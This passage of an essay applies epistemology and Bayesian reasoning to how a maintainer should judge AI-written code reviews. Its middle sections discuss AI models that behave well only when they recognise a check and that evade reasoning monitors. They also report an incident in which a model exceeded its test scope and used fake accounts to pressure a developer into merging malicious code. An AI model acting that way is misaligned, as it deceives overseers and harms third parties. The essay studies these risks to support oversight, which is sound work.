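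For that, the maintainer would want a record in software engineering. An earlier comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software benchmarks, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their own benchmark but called it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field if spread evenly. Even a perfect score on 19 tasks would leave an upper bound of about 15% on the error rate in that field.

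When a model gets a new version, the older version's record is a reasonable starting point, but the maintainer should be quick to replace it with results from the new one. Goldman similarly allows a novice to infer that people trained by a proven expert are probably competent too, though he notes that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. A month later, the next release of GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% again, while the next release of Fable averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, two models with equal averages had successors that scored 17 points apart.

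The maintainer also has to decide who grades the past reviews. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model shouldn't grade its own reviews.

### An author that behaves well only when someone checks

So far, the calculations have assumed that the author behaves in the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Suppose instead that there are two possibilities. An honest author does its best every time, and is good enough to make no errors on the checked cases. A strategic author behaves badly when it expects to get away with it, and errs on each checked case with probability m. The chance that the strategic author gets through n checks without an error is (1 − m)ⁿ, so a clean record favours the honest hypothesis by a factor of

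1 / (1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 0.01 and n is 300, the factor is about 20, which is substantial evidence. If m is 0.001, with the same n, the factor is only about 1.35. If m is 0, because the author always recognises a check and always behaves well during one, the factor is exactly 1 for any number of checks. Someone who initially thought there was a 2% chance that the author was strategic should still think so after a million clean results.

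The economist Joel Sobel explained in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) why someone would deliberately build such a record. In his model, a decision-maker repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend, with the same aims, or an enemy, with opposite ones. The decision-maker learns afterwards whether each piece of advice was true, and some decisions matter more than others. A lie exposes the enemy, who then loses all influence, so an enemy has a reason to give good advice while the stakes are low and to lie only when it would gain more from one lie than from remaining credible.

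If an AI may be acting strategically, its record on low-stakes decisions supports trust only in other low-stakes decisions. Three hundred good reviews of minor patches are weak evidence about how it will review the code that checks passwords. The maintainer still benefits from the good reviews, and can limit the damage from a bad one by never letting a single unchecked approval decide something very important.

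Something close to Sobel's story happened to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, pressed its overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on some machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it a few weeks later while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual.

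Jia Tan had signed the release with their own key, so a check of authorship would have correctly passed. Jia Tan's record as a contributor over more than two years made the attack possible. Freund discovered the attack by looking at what the software did.

The same arithmetic can apply to an AI model that doesn't plan like Sobel's enemy. Training may have taught the model to be more careful when a task looks like a test. The formula depends only on m, not on why m is low.

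It also suggests that the maintainer should plant flaws in ordinary-looking patches and submit them in the ordinary way, so that the author can't recognise the checks. Suppose a strategic author misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it thinks nobody is checking. Thirty clean results from checks it can't recognise would then favour honesty by a factor of about 24, slightly more than the 300 checks above with m at 0.01. Planted flaws won't catch an author that misbehaves only in one rare situation, such as when a file contains a certain phrase, unless a check happens to include that situation.

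### Evidence that models recognise tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that reports its safety tests, gives some reason to think that m could be low for current models. As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make its good test results less informative, because a model that recognises more of its tests could hide more bad behaviour. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching.

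A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access and without the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, which is close to what happened to Collin.

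Nine in 43 is about 21%. At that rate, someone who watched only ten runs would still have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. One explanation is that training improved, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being evaluated. These are roughly the honest and strategic hypotheses, and both predict good behaviour in tests. Deciding between them would require a different kind of evidence, such as how the models behave when they have no reason to suspect a test.

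The same problem affects claims about whole families of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims that conflict with what their developers intended) that nobody knows about. One argument relies on experience with the company's earlier models, which is a track record for the family. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that awareness of evaluations is more common than Anthropic believes, and that models' tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. Either would weaken the record, since the earlier models may have recognised their tests and the new model may not resemble them.

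METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

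That last point means that m may be close to 0. If a method would probably report low risk whether the risk was low or high, a report of low risk isn't much evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Some examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version would have judged the monitoring from a more flattering set of examples.

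### Would a theory of the author do better?

Fricker thinks a hearer can better judge whether to trust a speaker by using a theory of the speaker than by induction from her past accuracy. Such a theory is an account of the speaker's beliefs, desires and character, and of what she was in a position to know. Where the theory and the record conflict, Fricker thinks the hearer should follow the theory, because the record is only an observed pattern without an explanation.

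Her reason is that the hearer's main task is to explain why the speaker said this particular thing. Suppose a friend who has always been reliable tells you she has seen flying saucers. You can't tell from her record whether she is joking, someone has tricked her, or there really were flying saucers. You need to know more about her and her situation.

This seems right for the problems that a record can't solve. Clean results, however many, can't distinguish an honest author from one that recognises every check, but an account of what each was trained to do might. A theory could also help identify which tasks count as the same kind. If the maintainer knew that the agent finds missing length checks by comparing code with similar examples from its training, they could predict trouble with an unusual file format before seeing any errors.

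For an AI author, such a theory might start with the questions Goldman would have a juror ask about an eyewitness. Was she there, and how good is her eyesight? The log can show whether the agent opened the upload code and what its tests returned. Trials with planted flaws can show which flaws the agent can detect. The theory would also have to cover what training rewarded, since that is the closest thing a model has to a motive.

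Common sense covers much of this for people but not for models, and the arguments in Anthropic's report suggest that much remains to be understood. Besides experience with earlier models, Anthropic appeals to the results of its alignment assessment, to experience with training processes that researchers designed to cause trouble, and to the training its current models received. The last two come closest to a theory, because they concern how training produces a model's aims. But from each of them Anthropic concludes only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", whereas from each of the other two it concludes that hidden misalignment is "unlikely". Anthropic seems to put more confidence in observed behaviour than in its understanding of how that behaviour came about.

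Jurkovic and colleagues' conclusion rests on the modest theory that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It depends on the models showing their full abilities when tested, not on how they behaved in tests of their aims, and it becomes weaker with each more capable release.

So Fricker's rule needs a qualification for AI authors. Even if a model has a clean record, the maintainer should take seriously a good explanation of why it would do well in tests and badly elsewhere. But if a theory predicts that a model is reliable and the record contains mistakes, the maintainer should trust the record, because a theory about a new kind of system is much more likely to be wrong than common sense about a friend.

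The maintainer can apply the useful part of Fricker's advice to the upload patch without a complete theory of the model, by looking for the best explanation of this one verdict. If the log shows that the agent read the upload code and sent it an oversized file, which the program rejected, then the agent probably reported no flaw of that kind because there wasn't one. If the log shows that the agent read only the patch's description, then the description explains the verdict better than the code does, even after 300 correct reviews.

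## Looking for reasons to doubt

If the log shows that the agent read only the patch's description, the maintainer should stop relying on the agent's review. That isn't a reason to think the patch is flawed, because the agent may have approved a good patch without reading it. If an oversized file crashes the new upload code, the maintainer does have a reason to think the patch is flawed, however carefully the agent reviewed it.

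Both discoveries are defeaters. Reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that a hearer with an unanswered defeater isn't justified in believing what they were told, so the maintainer has to deal with defeaters whichever default they chose.

The philosopher John Pollock gave the standard account of how the two discoveries differ, which Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, quote and revise. Suppose that being in some state M, such as having read the review, is a reason to believe p, here that the patch introduces no security flaw. Another state, M*, is a defeater for that reason if someone could be in both states at once and the two together would not be a reason to believe p. The defeater is

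- rebutting if M* is also a reason to believe not-p
- undercutting if M* is also a reason to doubt or deny that one would not be in state M unless p were true.

The crash is a rebutting defeater, and the log entry is an undercutting one. A maintainer who relies on the review assumes that the agent wouldn't have written "no security flaw" if there were one, but an agent that saw only the description would probably have written that either way.

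Graham and Lyons point out that these definitions don't allow for evidence that weakens a reason without destroying it. They simplify the definitions so that a rebutting defeater is any reason to believe not-p, and an undercutting defeater is any reason to think one's grounds for p are inadequate. Both kinds can then be partial. If the agent ran only nine of the ten upload tests, its review is a little weaker than it seemed, but not worthless.

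After a complete undercutting defeater, the maintainer should go back to whatever they would have thought of the patch without the review. A rebutting defeater can take them further, though not always to the opposite belief. Graham and Lyons describe David, who is indoors when Edwina phones to say that it is raining and Fiona then phones to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one over the other, so he shouldn't believe either. Similarly, if a second model with an equally good record reports a flaw, the maintainer should suspend judgement and look at the line it names.

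The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* adds reason-defeating defeaters, which show that the ground for a belief is itself false. Mark believes that his computer has a hardware problem because his wife says that Peter, an expert, told her so. He then learns that she had been talking to John, who knows little about computers. Peter's word is as good as ever, but Mark never had it. A maintainer who discovers that a reseller's "GPT-5" was really a small model is in Mark's position. In Fricker's argument, the premise that S asserted that P has gone. (A doubt about competence or sincerity concerns her other premise, that S is trustworthy. It counts as undercutting here because the maintainer's ground is the report.)

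### Doubts one has and doubts one ought to have

Jennifer Lackey calls a person's doubt or belief a doxastic defeater if it indicates that another of their beliefs is false or unreliable. A normative defeater is a doubt or belief that a person ought to have, given their evidence, and that would be a doxastic defeater if they had it. In her example, a reliable optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice dismisses this for no good reason, walks outside and sees a car accident. She doesn't doubt that the accident happened, but she ought to. A maintainer would be like Alice if they read the developer's warning that this version often overlooks missing length checks, dismissed it for no good reason and merged the patch.

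Lackey also holds that a doxastic defeater needs no supporting evidence. If so, a maintainer with a groundless hunch that the model is useless can't justifiably believe its reviews. Similarly, Alvin Plantinga thinks that if a cognitive disorder makes someone believe their head is made of glass, they now have a defeater for their old belief that they are flesh and bone.

Graham and Lyons reply that when two beliefs conflict, rationality requires giving up at least one, but not necessarily the older one. The maintainer should give up the hunch, since the review is supported by evidence and the hunch isn't. They think the opposite view is tempting because phrases like "given that you believe it" are ambiguous. Someone who believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram ought, *given that belief*, to be willing to put a hand in, but it doesn't follow that they should put a hand in.

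Graham and Lyons seem right, and their point applies to blanket distrust of AI. An overseer who rejects a well-tested model's review simply because a machine wrote it hasn't found a defeater, since the doubt counts against the review only if other evidence supports it.

### Removing a doubt

A defeater can itself have a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a well-known case in which you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother then says Tom was abroad and his identical twin was in the library, so you are no longer justified in believing that Tom took the book. When you learn that she is a compulsive liar, you are justified in believing it again.

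Suppose the maintainer gets an email saying that the developer has recalled the version that reviewed the patch. The review regains its full weight if the maintainer discovers that the email is a hoax and there was no recall. The same is true if the recall is real but covers only heavily compressed builds, and this review came from an uncompressed one. In that case, the maintainer can still believe in the recall but ignore it when judging this review.

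If the maintainer uploaded an oversized file and the program rejected it, they would have a new reason to think the patch is safe from oversized files. But the review would be no stronger as evidence about everything else.

### What an author's name can reveal

Once the maintainer knows exactly which system wrote the review, they can look up reasons to distrust it. For example:

- Other users have found that this version misses flaws in uploads that arrive in several pieces.
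- The developer has recalled the version. (A recall to save money would not be a defeater.)
- The patch is in a programming language on which nobody has tested the model.
- The operator is the contributor, who wants the patch merged, or the model that reviewed the patch also wrote it. Hong's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work makes the second case a real worry.

The known fault, a recall for poor accuracy and the operator's interest are undercutting defeaters. The untested language seems closer to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a no-reason defeater, which is realising that one has no reason for a belief of a kind that needs one. Fricker would say that this belief needs a reason. She lets hearers presume that a stranger is competent about everyday matters, such as the stranger's own name or what is in plain view, but not about subjects on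 which people are often wrong. For those subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

Because the name leads to so many possible faults, one might conclude that provenance is better at lowering trust than at raising it. This is true in one sense. Suppose that one in ten reviews reaching the maintainer comes from a recalled version, whose "no flaw" verdicts are right 70% of the time. The rest come from versions that are right 96% of the time. If the maintainer doesn't know which version wrote a review, its verdict has a

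0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 93.4%

chance of being right. Learning that the recalled version wrote it lowers this by 23.4 percentage points, and learning that another version did raises it by only 2.6. But the good news comes nine times as often, so the changes exactly balance on average. They have to, since a maintainer who expected to end up less confident after checking the name should already be less confident.

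The reader's starting attitude also matters. An anti-reductionist trusts the review from the start, so learning about its author mostly gives her a chance to find reasons to trust it less. A reductionist starts without trust and needs the author's name to find a track record that could justify trusting the review.

Provenance can also restore a belief that someone had come to doubt. Suppose the maintainer hears that the contributor once sent another project a forged review, and now doubts that the model wrote this one. If the model's provider signed the review when the model produced it, and the signature covers a hash of the patch, that is good evidence against forgery. As far as forgery is concerned, the maintainer can then give the review about as much weight as before the rumour. They should still worry that the contributor requested ten genuine reviews and forwarded the best.

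If the review is a forgery, the maintainer can no longer rely on its favourable report. The forgery is also some evidence that the patch is bad, because people with clean patches seldom need to forge reviews. It is therefore both a reason-defeating defeater and a partial rebutting one.

### Which doubts a valid signature removes

A valid signature is evidence only of authenticity and integrity, so it can reduce doubts about those but not about competence, sincerity or steering.

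The main logical route to false assurance is treating the answer to one doubt as an answer to all of them. The maintainer feels uneasy about a report without knowing why, runs the one check that gives a definite result, sees that the signature is valid and stops worrying. But removing one reason for doubt restores only the support that it had taken away. If the maintainer suspected forgery and also knew that the agent never opened the upload code, a valid signature would settle the suspicion of forgery, but the review would still be worthless as evidence about that code.

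A signature can make another doubt more serious. Before checking it, the maintainer could hope that the recalled version hadn't written this review. Once the signature establishes that it did, the maintainer knows the recall applies.

In the TanStack attack, people wrongly took a valid signature as evidence of an isolated build. The SANS Internet Storm Center described the attack as the first documented one to spread malware through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, with valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes the level. Level 3 requires a build platform to keep builds from interfering with each other and from reaching the signing key. TanStack's platform did neither, and npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

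Insisting on the right repository and workflow wouldn't have helped users either, since the records named both correctly. The reason for doubt was that both build runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. SLSA says that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes, but that standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. A maintainer should be just as suspicious of a confident review from an agent whose run crashed halfway through.

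SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties who build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. The maintainer can do something similar by running the review again on another machine. This might expose an attacker who controlled the first machine, but not an instruction hidden in the patch, because that would steer the second review too.

### When a missing signature is a reason for doubt

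A missing signature is a reason for doubt only if a genuine output would probably have had one. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compares the registry entries for one of them, 1.14.1, and the genuine version before it, 1.14.0. The genuine entry recorded that the project's automated workflow had published the release, but the malicious one had no such record because the attacker had published it directly from the stolen account. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, notes that neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and suggests using this as a warning sign.

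The same attacker published the other malicious version, 0.30.4, on the same day, but in an older line of releases. Datadog Security Labs reports that, according to the account's owner, automated publishing was set up for the 1.x line, while the older line still relied on a long-lived access token. Genuine releases in the older line therefore presumably had no workflow record either, so a missing record was evidence against the 1.x version but would have given little or no warning about 0.30.4.

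An internal review pipeline that signs everything is like the 1.x line. Suppose it signs 999 of every 1,000 genuine reviews, and that forgers can't sign at all. A missing signature is then a thousand times as common among forgeries as among genuine reviews. But if one review in 10,000 is a forgery, then 10,000 reviews will include about ten unsigned genuine ones and one forgery, so an unsigned review has about a one-in-eleven chance of being forged. That is reason enough for the maintainer to hold the patch and ask the operator what happened, but not to accuse anyone.

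On the open web, by contrast, hardly any images have C2PA records, so a viewer who treats a missing record as a reason for doubt will doubt almost every image there.

### How hard an overseer has to look

So far, the maintainer has come across the defeaters by chance. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer also has to look for them. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, reads Burge's Acceptance Principle as saying that only reasons already available to the hearer count against believing, and that she doesn't have to rule out others in advance.

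Sanford Goldberg imagines Polyanna, who is so trusting that she would believe a speaker even if she had good reason not to. Erika tells her something that there happens to be no reason to doubt. Goldberg thinks that Polyanna's belief still isn't justified, because she would have believed Erika either way. A script that merges every patch with a validly signed "no flaw" report has the same fault. It never reads the log, so it would merge the patch even if the log contained strong reasons to doubt the report.

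Fricker argues that a hearer who must always be on the lookout for signs of untrustworthiness has, in effect, a duty to assess the speaker. Anti-reductionists who accept this duty have given up the right to trust without assessment. They keep only a rule for assessing speakers, which is to presume them trustworthy until something suggests otherwise. Fricker herself accepts a limited version of this rule, under which hearers may presume that a speaker is sincere on any topic but competent only on everyday ones. She expects hearers to be ready to notice and respond to warning signs, not to investigate everyone as a security service would.

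The two sides still disagree about what to do when the search finds nothing either way, but a thorough search usually produces some positive evidence. For example, a maintainer might check whether the agent skipped the upload code and find that it opened the file and tested the length limit, which is some evidence in the review's favour.

Herbert objects that if the only goal is to have mostly true beliefs, looking for signs of untrustworthiness is redundant wherever most speakers are honest, because blind trust already does well there. Herbert thinks most people are honest because liars risk guilt, resentment and exclusion. These pressures don't obviously work on a model, though they may work on its operator. The maintainer would have to test the model to learn how often it is right. Even if nearly all its verdicts were right, one wrong verdict could let an attacker in, and reading the log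 takes a few minutes. Herbert's argument is about what knowledge requires, so it doesn't count against reading the log to avoid that risk.

Simion argues in *Defeat* that evidence can defeat a belief even if it never enters the believer's mind. In her example, Bill is a sexist scientist who stops listening whenever women talk about science. His colleague Mary gives him conclusive evidence that his experiment was flawed. Bill doesn't take in a word and goes on believing his result, but he is no longer justified in believing it. Simion defines a defeater as a fact that one is in a position to know and that makes the belief less probable on one's evidence. She distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to *come to know* it. You could find out what is happening next door by walking over, but you aren't in a position to know it from where you are sitting.

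On this view, a warning printed beside the agent's verdict is a defeater even if the maintainer habitually skips such warnings, but a bug report on another project's website usually isn't.

Simion makes an exception for facts that someone's role requires them to find out. Dr Jones, who hasn't kept up with his field, still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, although it is common knowledge that bacteria do. He isn't justified, unlike Gerry, a layperson whose doctor told him the same thing years ago. The maintainer of widely installed software seems more like Dr Jones. They should follow recall notices for the tools they rely on, and a notice counts against their belief even if they haven't read it. A hobbyist who merges the patch into a private copy is more like Gerry.

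Goldberg explains such duties by what society expects of people in a role. Simion objects that a society might expect people to ignore women's testimony, and appeals instead to the role's purpose. Graham and Lyons hold, more narrowly, that only states a person is already in can supply defeaters. Otherwise, they argue, having an unopened encyclopedia nearby would justify you in believing everything in it. Simion replies that their restriction implies Bill is not at fault.

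The maintainer doesn't have to settle this disagreement, since even someone who thinks an unread recall notice leaves the belief justified can agree that it was careless not to read it. The disagreement may matter more for an AI overseer. Simion's account depends on what a given type of knower can easily take in. An overseer with the whole log in its input seems to be in a position to know what the log shows. One that would have to fetch the log is not, unless fetching it is part of its role. Fetching the log takes seconds, so whoever designs the overseer should make it part of the role.

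### A checklist for the upload patch

The checklist starts with the patch itself, because a proven flaw makes the other questions unnecessary. The next item is who wrote the report, because the maintainer needs to know that to look up the right faults or the right log.

| | Reason to doubt | Kind of defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test or another reviewer has found a flaw | Rebutting | Proof that the finding is mistaken; otherwise, fix the patch |
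| 2 | The named model may not have written the report, for instance because an expected signature is missing | Reason-defeating | A valid signature from the provider, with a separate check for revocation, or confirmation from the provider's own records |
| 3 | Someone may have changed the report, or the patch since the review | Reason-defeating | Matching hashes for both, or a new review |
| 4 | This version has a known fault, or the developer has recalled it | Undercutting | Evidence that the fault or recall doesn't affect this build or this kind of patch |
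| 5 | Nobody has tested the model on this kind of code | No-reason | Good results on planted flaws of the same kind, which the model can't recognise as a test |
| 6 | The agent didn't open the upload code, or its run failed | Undercutting | A complete new run whose log shows the missing work |
| 7 | The agent's own notes record a problem that its report leaves out | Undercutting, and rebutting if the problem is a security flaw | A test showing that the problem isn't real |
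| 8 | Whoever arranged the review wants the patch merged | Undercutting | A new review that the maintainer arranges |
| 9 | An outsider may have steered the agent | Undercutting | A new run on a clean machine, after removing any hidden instructions from what the agent reads |

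## Working out how much to believe, and when to check the content instead

Suppose the maintainer works through the checklist and finds nothing alarming, but two doubts remain. The signature is valid, but a thief could have used the key, and the model usually catches flaws in upload code but misses some. The maintainer has to combine these doubts to decide how confident to be that the patch is safe, and probability theory has a rule for doing so.

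### The rule

The maintainer first estimates how likely the patch was to be safe before anyone reviewed it. ("Safe" is short here for "introduces no security flaw".) The rule needs three more numbers:

- a, the probability that the named model wrote the report and nobody altered it, judged before reading the verdict
- t, the chance that the report says "safe" if the patch is safe
- f, the chance that the report says "safe" if the patch is not safe

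Because the maintainer isn't certain who wrote the report, t and f are weighted averages over the named model and whoever else might have written it:

t = a × t_named + (1 − a) × t_other

f = a × f_named + (1 − a) × f_other

Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the report = odds before the report × t/f

The odds are the probability that the patch is safe divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio, t/f, is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, so a report with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

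Suppose the odds start out even. The named model is a good reviewer that says "safe" about 95% of safe patches and 10% of flawed ones. The only other possible source is an impostor who wants the patch merged and says "safe" 95% of the time, whatever the patch is like. If a is 0.90, then t is 0.95 and

f = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.185

The likelihood ratio is about 5.1, and the probability that the patch is safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.185), or 0.837.

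Now suppose the model's provider confirms from its own records that the model wrote this report. This raises a to 0.999 and the probability that the patch is safe to 0.904. If a were 1, that probability would be 0.905.

A weak reviewer that says "safe" about 60% of flawed patches gives very different results:

| Probability that the named model wrote the report | Belief that the patch is safe, good reviewer | Belief that the patch is safe, weak reviewer |
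|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.837 | 0.599 |
| 0.999 | 0.904 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.613 |

The maintainer has to estimate *a* before reading the verdict, because the verdict is evidence about who wrote the report. The impostor approves more patches than the good reviewer, so a verdict of "safe" raises the chance that an impostor wrote the report from 10% to about 17%. The formula already accounts for this. A maintainer who lowered *a* to 0.83 after reading the verdict and then applied the formula would count the same evidence twice and get 0.795, which is too low.

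### Why proof of origin can't raise belief past the author's own reliability

Better evidence of authorship makes it more likely that the output came from the named source rather than the alternative, so its value depends on how much the two sources differ. The impostor calls 95% of flawed patches "safe", compared with 10% for the good reviewer and 60% for the weak one. The same evidence therefore raises belief in a "safe" verdict by nearly seven percentage points when the named source is the good reviewer, but by just over one when it is the weak reviewer.

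If the two possible sources were equally good, it wouldn't matter which one wrote the report. Proof of origin can even lower belief in the report. If the named model is the weak reviewer and the only alternative is the good one, belief falls from 0.633 when a is 0.90 to 0.613 when the maintainer is certain the weak one wrote it.

At even odds, belief in a fully authenticated report is t/(t + f), using the named author's own figures. Improving the signature can't raise it further. With a at 0.999, perfect proof of authorship would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a reviewer that missed 5% of flaws instead of 10% would raise belief to 0.949. So a project whose signatures already work well should probably focus next on finding a better reviewer or measuring how good its present one is. Measuring may be more urgent than it looks, because if the 10% came from a trial in which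 the model missed 3 of 30 planted flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, and belief anywhere from 0.98 to 0.78.

Authorship matters less when the report is bad news. If the report says that the patch has a flaw, the maintainer should be 94.2% sure of it when a is 0.90, and 94.7% sure when a is 1. An impostor who wants the patch merged rarely reports a flaw, so a report of one probably came from the model anyway. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) makes a related point about arguments. A conservative policy institute's argument for a carbon tax is different evidence from the same argument made by an expected supporter, because the institute may be giving something up by making it. Loi adds that an unexpected position doesn't by itself establish that the source is genuine or that it gave anything up. If a rival might forge a report of a flaw to keep the patch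 out, the maintainer has to account for that possibility, and reports of flaws then need authenticating too.

### A second report

Suppose the maintainer is certain that the good reviewer wrote the report, and a different model also returns "safe". If the second model has the same error rates, and its blind spots are unrelated to the first model's, the maintainer can multiply the odds by 9.5 again, which raises belief from 0.905 to 0.989.

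A second review by the same model adds much less. The maintainer already knows the result of the first review, so the value of the second depends on how often the model passes a flawed patch that it has already passed once. Suppose it does so 80% of the time, because it usually misses the same flaw for the same reason, and still passes 95% of safe patches. The likelihood ratio of the second report is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and belief rises only to 0.919.

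Doubts about authorship can also make reports depend on each other. Suppose two reports have the same signature, a is 0.90, and anyone who had stolen the key would have forged both, with the same verdict. Even if the model's mistakes on separate runs were independent, two "safe" reports would raise belief only to 0.897. More reports could not raise it above about 0.90, because they make it less likely that the model made a mistake but don't affect the chance that a thief wrote them all. With a at 0.999, the same two reports would raise belief to 0.988. Proof of origin is therefore more useful for a set of reports than for a single one, provided that the reports would otherwise be good evidence.

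### What the calculation assumes

Philosophers have used this kind of calculation to defend reductionism against the charge that it asks too much of hearers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Owen, Jordan Howard Sobel and Goldman have given Bayesian accounts of how a hearer can acquire positive reasons to accept what a speaker says. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either fully reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The impostor above is a randomiser that outputs "safe" 95% of the time. The named model is neither, since it is informative but makes mistakes.

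Such models are easy to use because they make simplifying assumptions, and a few of these are doubtful for the upload patch.

The calculation uses the same a whether or not the patch is safe. But people with safe patches have little reason to forge reviews. Suppose the report is genuine 99% of the time when the patch is safe and 81% of the time when it isn't, which still averages 90% at even odds. Then f is 0.2615, and belief falls from 0.837 to 0.784. Proving that the model wrote the report now raises belief by 12 points, which is more than in the first calculation.

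The maintainer also needs figures for the alternative source, but nobody has a track record for an unknown forger, so the 95% is a guess. The guess matters at a = 0.90, where belief would be 0.872 if the alternative approved only half of flawed patches. At a = 0.999, the same change would hardly affect belief. Good provenance therefore lets the maintainer stop guessing about strangers and focus on the one author they can test.

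Finally, the formula doesn't supply the starting odds, and an overseer who thinks only about the reviewer will overlook them. If 95% of patches from a trusted colleague are safe, the good reviewer's authenticated approval raises the probability that a patch is safe to 99.4%. If only 10% of patches from some other source are safe, the same approval raises it to only 51%, so nearly half of the approved patches would be unsafe.

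### When a check settles the matter

So far, the maintainer has treated the report as evidence about the patch without examining the patch itself. Checking the content adds evidence that doesn't depend on the author. If the check is conclusive, meaning that it never passes a false claim, then a claim that passes is certain, whoever made it and however unlikely it seemed before. Loi similarly holds that ignoring the source is appropriate for claims one can inspect directly, but throws away real evidence when one is relying on testimony.

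Mathematics provides the clearest cases. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. For decades, mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator (one that never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor) on an infinite-dimensional, separable, complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result and its history.

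Throughout that history, a reader who trusted claims because of who made them could have been badly misled. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Other mathematicians found a gap within days, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper. In 2023, Per Enflo posted a paper that also claimed the answer was yes for Hilbert spaces. He had helped to settle the corresponding question for the wider class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so on track record alone, few people were more credible on this problem.

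Mathematicians can decide whether to believe Claude's result without weighing Claude's reputation against Enflo's, because the result comes with a version written in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the Lean version leaves no gaps, uses only the three standard axioms, and has passed two external checkers. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat these checks. Historians can still use the signature to decide whom to credit.

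The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities express "full confidence" that it is correct and give four reasons, none of which concerns who wrote it: the hypothesis is stated correctly, the code compiles, the code proves the hypothesis as stated, and several independent checkers accept the proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, has said that nobody understands the proof but he has never been more confident in one, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

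Readers had less evidence in October, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors. None of the three came with Lean code, so a reader who couldn't follow the arguments had only OpenAI's name to judge them by.

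### What a proof checker leaves open

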